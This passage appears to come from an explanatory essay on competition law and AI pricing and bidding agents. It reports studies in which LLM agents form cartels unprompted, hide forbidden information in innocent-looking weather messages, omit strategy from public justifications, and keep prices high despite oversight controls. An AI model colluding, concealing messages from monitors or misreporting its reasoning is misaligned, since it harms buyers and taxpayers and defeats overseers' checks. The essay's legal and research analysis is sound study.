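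Software that shades each client's bids using only published auction results carries much less legal risk. The Third Circuit accepted that competitors may use the same tools separately, as petrol stations might use identical spreadsheets. The difficult case is a vendor that trains one model on all its clients' private values and bids, then tells each client how little it needs to bid to win. Even if the clients have never spoken to each other, if each knows that its data help to hold down its rivals' bids, that knowledge could establish the "rim", the agreement among competitors that a hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires.

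An advertising agency with competing clients raises a similar problem. Even if the agency may lawfully coordinate their bids on its own initiative, the advertisers would have a weaker defence if they understood and accepted that it was using their confidential budgets to suppress each other's bids.

### Limits on pooled data

The best-known settlement over pooled data involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described the proposed consent judgment, filed on 24 November 2025, in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. Under it, RealPage may use rental data only if they are at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The wider litigation continues. By November 2026 the department had reached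 a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a court had let a group of states pursue RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster.

The RealPage judgment does not bind vendors of bidding software, and similar terms would be drastic in advertising. A tool that predicts the winning bid for an impression needs recent data, and most of what it learned from data twelve months old would be useless. A better rule for auctions might restrict whose data a tool may use, since even very recent results are harmless if the seller gives them to every bidder and the bidders don't use them to police a cartel.

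California has gone further with AB 325, which amended the state's competition law, the Cartwright Act, and has been in force since January 2026. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* describes it as the first state law to make coercive use of a common pricing algorithm illegal per se. The coercion rule would cover a vendor that pressures its customers to follow its recommendations, but not two bidders whose separate algorithms learn to bid low on their own.

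The CMA is investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a hotel data tool owned by CoStar. It opened the case in February 2026 and planned to gather information until August. As of June, it had not decided whether it had enough evidence to make formal allegations, according to the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026).

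The European Commission had not made any algorithmic pricing investigation public by March 2026, but officials had confirmed that several confidential ones were under way, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission was also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion. Some national cases concern problems other than collusion. Germany, for example, stopped a large online platform from controlling its sellers' prices by algorithm, treating the practice as abuse of a dominant position.

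### Agents agree in messages nobody ordered

Language-model bidders can produce what looks like ordinary evidence of a cartel without any person having planned one. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers formed cartels although their prompts explained only how to send messages and that they could send an empty one to stay silent. If a person had sent a competitor Grok 4's minimum-price proposal from the transcripts described earlier, and the competitor had accepted, a prosecutor would have a strong case.

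In his May speech, Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A prosecutor would therefore ask what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. Owners who deliberately send agents to arrange a cartel are as guilty as if they had arranged it themselves. The Sherman Act requires intentional conduct, but defendants need not know that the conduct is a crime, and a lawyer's approval is no defence.

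This reasoning is less helpful when the owners did not know their agent was colluding. Suppose a company gives its bidding agent the goal of maximising profit and a way to message rivals, and the agent arranges a bid rotation with them on its first day. If a manager reads the messages and leaves the agent running, the manager is knowingly relying on the cartel. Deliberately not reading the messages may not protect managers either, since A&O Shearman expects the department to treat wilful blindness like knowledge. But if the company finds the messages the next morning and shuts the agent down, it is hard to identify anyone who intended to rig a bid.

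The company might still be liable. US law generally holds companies responsible for employees who rig bids as part of their jobs, even against company policy. A court could treat an agent's messages the same way, but A&O Shearman notes that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. Glad cites a 2023 article in which Asil and Wollmann conclude that criminal liability is probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. At least one person knows about the exchange in that example, but possibly nobody would if both sides used software.

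The strongest argument for holding the owner responsible is that a person chose to connect the agent to its rivals. A bidder in a sealed auction rarely has a good reason to message its competitors before bidding, so a company can avoid most of the danger by blocking those messages, though some may remain. The CMA mentions an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents learned to hide forbidden information in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

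Glad told his audience that he was not making law or previewing a theory for bringing charges. His department's position could also fail in court. A&O Shearman compares it with the department's 2016 warning that it would prosecute employers for agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The department lost most of the prosecutions it brought over the following decade. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad was careful in September 2026 not to overstate the Third Circuit's ruling. He pointed out that it came at an early stage of a private lawsuit, whereas prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

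### Agents learn low bids in silence

Two companies that separately install learning bidders, and never share data or messages, have not agreed to anything. If both bidders settle on 0.30 for an item worth 1, the seller can show that the bids were parallel and that each bidder passed up an easy profit. The companies can respond with records showing that neither knew what the other was running. Under current US law that defense would probably succeed, whether the bids are low because each bidder would punish a defection or because neither has learned that a higher bid would earn more.

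US courts require more than harmful conduct, because the same bids can be lawful or criminal depending on whether the bidders reached an understanding. Keppo and colleagues rightly argue that high prices hurt consumers regardless of the thinking behind them, but they also argue that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct rather than thought. Tran and Yu come closer to the legal position when they write that competition law, which targets agreements between people, may not reach such outcomes.

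A company may choose an algorithm because it softens competition. The CMA describes software that reacts predictably to rivals, follows a price leader and punishes deviations. If a company adopts such software alone, the UK prohibition applies only to the extent that the resulting conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. The same would apply to an owner in Conjeaud's model who turns off exploration because the rival's algorithm is still exploring. But two owners who promised each other to turn it off would have made a fairly traditional agreement.

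The CMA can also address silent coordination through a market investigation, which lets it impose remedies without showing that firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. It could, for instance, examine what sellers tell bidders after an auction. This power suits a problem that may come from a poor exploration setting in a bidding algorithm rather than from wrongdoing. The disadvantage is that the remedies address future conduct and do not compensate sellers for past losses, whereas a successful lawsuit can.

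### Logs and insiders

Moving a cartel into software can make it easier to prove. Glad points out that automated bids, queries to a language model and changes to a program's settings all leave records. A software bidder's log might also show investigators which other bids it evaluated. His department's Procurement Collusion Strike Force, a group of agencies that looks for rigged public contracts, has trained more than 47,000 people to recognise suspicious bidding and has obtained more than 85 convictions.

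Logs are most useful when there was an agreement for them to record. A language model's written reasoning can be accurate and still reveal no collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared pricing agents' written explanations with what influenced their prices. In a market with three sellers, GPT-5's explanations matched its behaviour more closely than those of the other models tested, but its prices stayed above the competitive level. An investigator who checked only whether its explanations were accurate would have missed the high prices.

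Software also increases the number of people who might report a cartel. Executives can keep a secret among themselves, but Glad expects engineers, data scientists and account managers to know how a shared pricing tool works. Since July 2025 the Justice Department has offered them rewards for reporting. In January 2026 it announced its first reward, $1 million, to a person whose information led to charges over bid rigging in online used-vehicle auctions. The case is relevant here because the auctions were online, though Glad did not suggest that software had chosen the bids.

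A whistleblower can normally expect 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected if criminal penalties come to at least $1 million, according to *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*. The crime must also affect the postal service. The vehicle case met this condition because somebody had mailed car titles. A cartel among advertising bidders that operate entirely online might have more trouble meeting it, though a mailed invoice could be enough.

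Rewards for informants also press companies to report their own cartels quickly. The first company to do so can escape conviction under the department's leniency policy, but it may lose that chance if an employee reports first. The CMA offers rewards of up to £250,000, and its leniency policy now covers companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency do little against silent learning, because an insider may have nothing to report.

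### Should the law ban algorithms or outcomes?

The argument against changing the law is that it already covers most of the collusion people can arrange. Competitors who agree by email to rig bids are still rigging them when software places the bids, and the hotel rulings suggest that judges can apply old rules to pooled data. The Third Circuit, however, agreed with researchers who warn that existing law may not be fully equipped for future technology.

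In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms themselves, in particular those that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Judges look for communication between people partly because they cannot inspect a manager's thinking to see how the manager would respond to a rival. They can examine an algorithm, or feed it test data and watch how it responds. Hartline and colleagues would instead require firms to show that their algorithms do not keep passing up profit, as measured by swap regret.

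Hartline's audit would catch some bidders that a Harrington-style ban on punishment would miss. When two Q-learning bidders are stuck at 0.30, each earns 0.35 on average but could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35, so each has a regret of at least 0.30 per auction and would fail the audit. If neither would respond to a higher bid from the other, a test for punishment would find none. The ban would also reach those of Tran and Yu's trained sellers that matched price cuts, but not those that ignored them. The audit would catch both kinds, because either could have immediately earned more by undercutting.

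The audit looks better from the seller's side, since the seller loses the same money either way. But it would penalise companies for learning independently. The Third Circuit quotes an earlier ruling in which judges worried about punishing "unilateral, independent conduct of competitors". A small advertiser might buy standard bidding software, set it to maximise profit and never contact a rival. Fining that advertiser because two programs failed to explore enough would be hard to justify, and the advertiser might not know how to avoid the next fine.

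A bidder can fail the audit even when it works exactly as its owner wants. In Bichler and colleagues' model with two advertisers that maximise return on investment, an advertiser with a value of 0.8 bids 0.21 and wins 80 per cent of the time, for an average profit of 0.47. If it bid just over 0.25, it would win every time and earn 0.55. An auditor who measured regret in profit would conclude that it was holding back, when it was only maximising return on investment instead. A regulator could not simply forbid low bids either, because it would need to know what each item was worth to each bidder.

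The Chicago School of antitrust raises a more basic objection, which SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* summarises: too little regulation is better than too much, the overall effects of tacit collusion are ambiguous, and markets tend to correct themselves. This view has some support in auctions, since low bids waste nothing when every bidder values the item equally. But when bidders have private values, taking turns to win regardless of those values does waste money, and in public procurement taxpayers bear the buyer's loss.

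The evidence that competition will correct the problem is mixed. Keppo and colleagues' language-model sellers charged 22 per cent above the competitive price when there were two sellers and 36 per cent above it when there were three. The markup fell to 11 per cent with four sellers and 3 per cent with five. Adding a third competitor may therefore not be enough, and many contracts attract three or fewer bidders.

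The objection about punishing innocent learning is much weaker if regulators order a company that fails an audit to fix its algorithm instead of fining it. The company would know what was wrong, and algorithms that keep swap regret low already exist. Regulators could reserve penalties for companies that ignored the order.

### What compliance controls do to a language model

Both kinds of reform assume that a company, when told to, can make its agent compete again. The CMA already suggests testing how a language model responds to different wording and explicitly instructing it not to collude. Since November 2024, the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors has included questions about whether a company assesses the antitrust risks of its AI and pricing software. In Glad's example, a company that answers "We just follow the model" does not have meaningful controls.

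A 2026 experiment suggests that the same control can work on one model and fail on another. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models repeatedly set prices in a two-seller market. They compared three controls: logging the model's actions, asking it once to revise its price, and vetoing the price.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought prices to the competitive level |
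| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | The request to revise pushed prices past the competitive level |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed above the competitive level under all three controls |

The models' notes contain a possible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 described the competitive price as a discovery about the market. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the regulator's limit as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a boundary to stay just within. A company that tested a control on one model and then switched to another could lose the control's protection even if its compliance policy stayed the same.

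Anto and Vazquez also compared three places where an agent might reveal its strategy: its private notes, its public justification for a price, and a form on which it had to declare what it was doing. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes. At other times the notes did not reveal the strategy clearly either. The declaration was the most informative, but none of the three was reliable for every model.

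These agents were setting prices, and a veto is harder to design for a first-price auction. Instead of a maximum price, the compliance team would have to set a minimum bid, based on the bidder's value and an estimate of the competition. A model that behaved like GPT-5.4 mini might then always bid just above the minimum, so the rule might help the seller little more than a reserve price did against Q-learning bidders.
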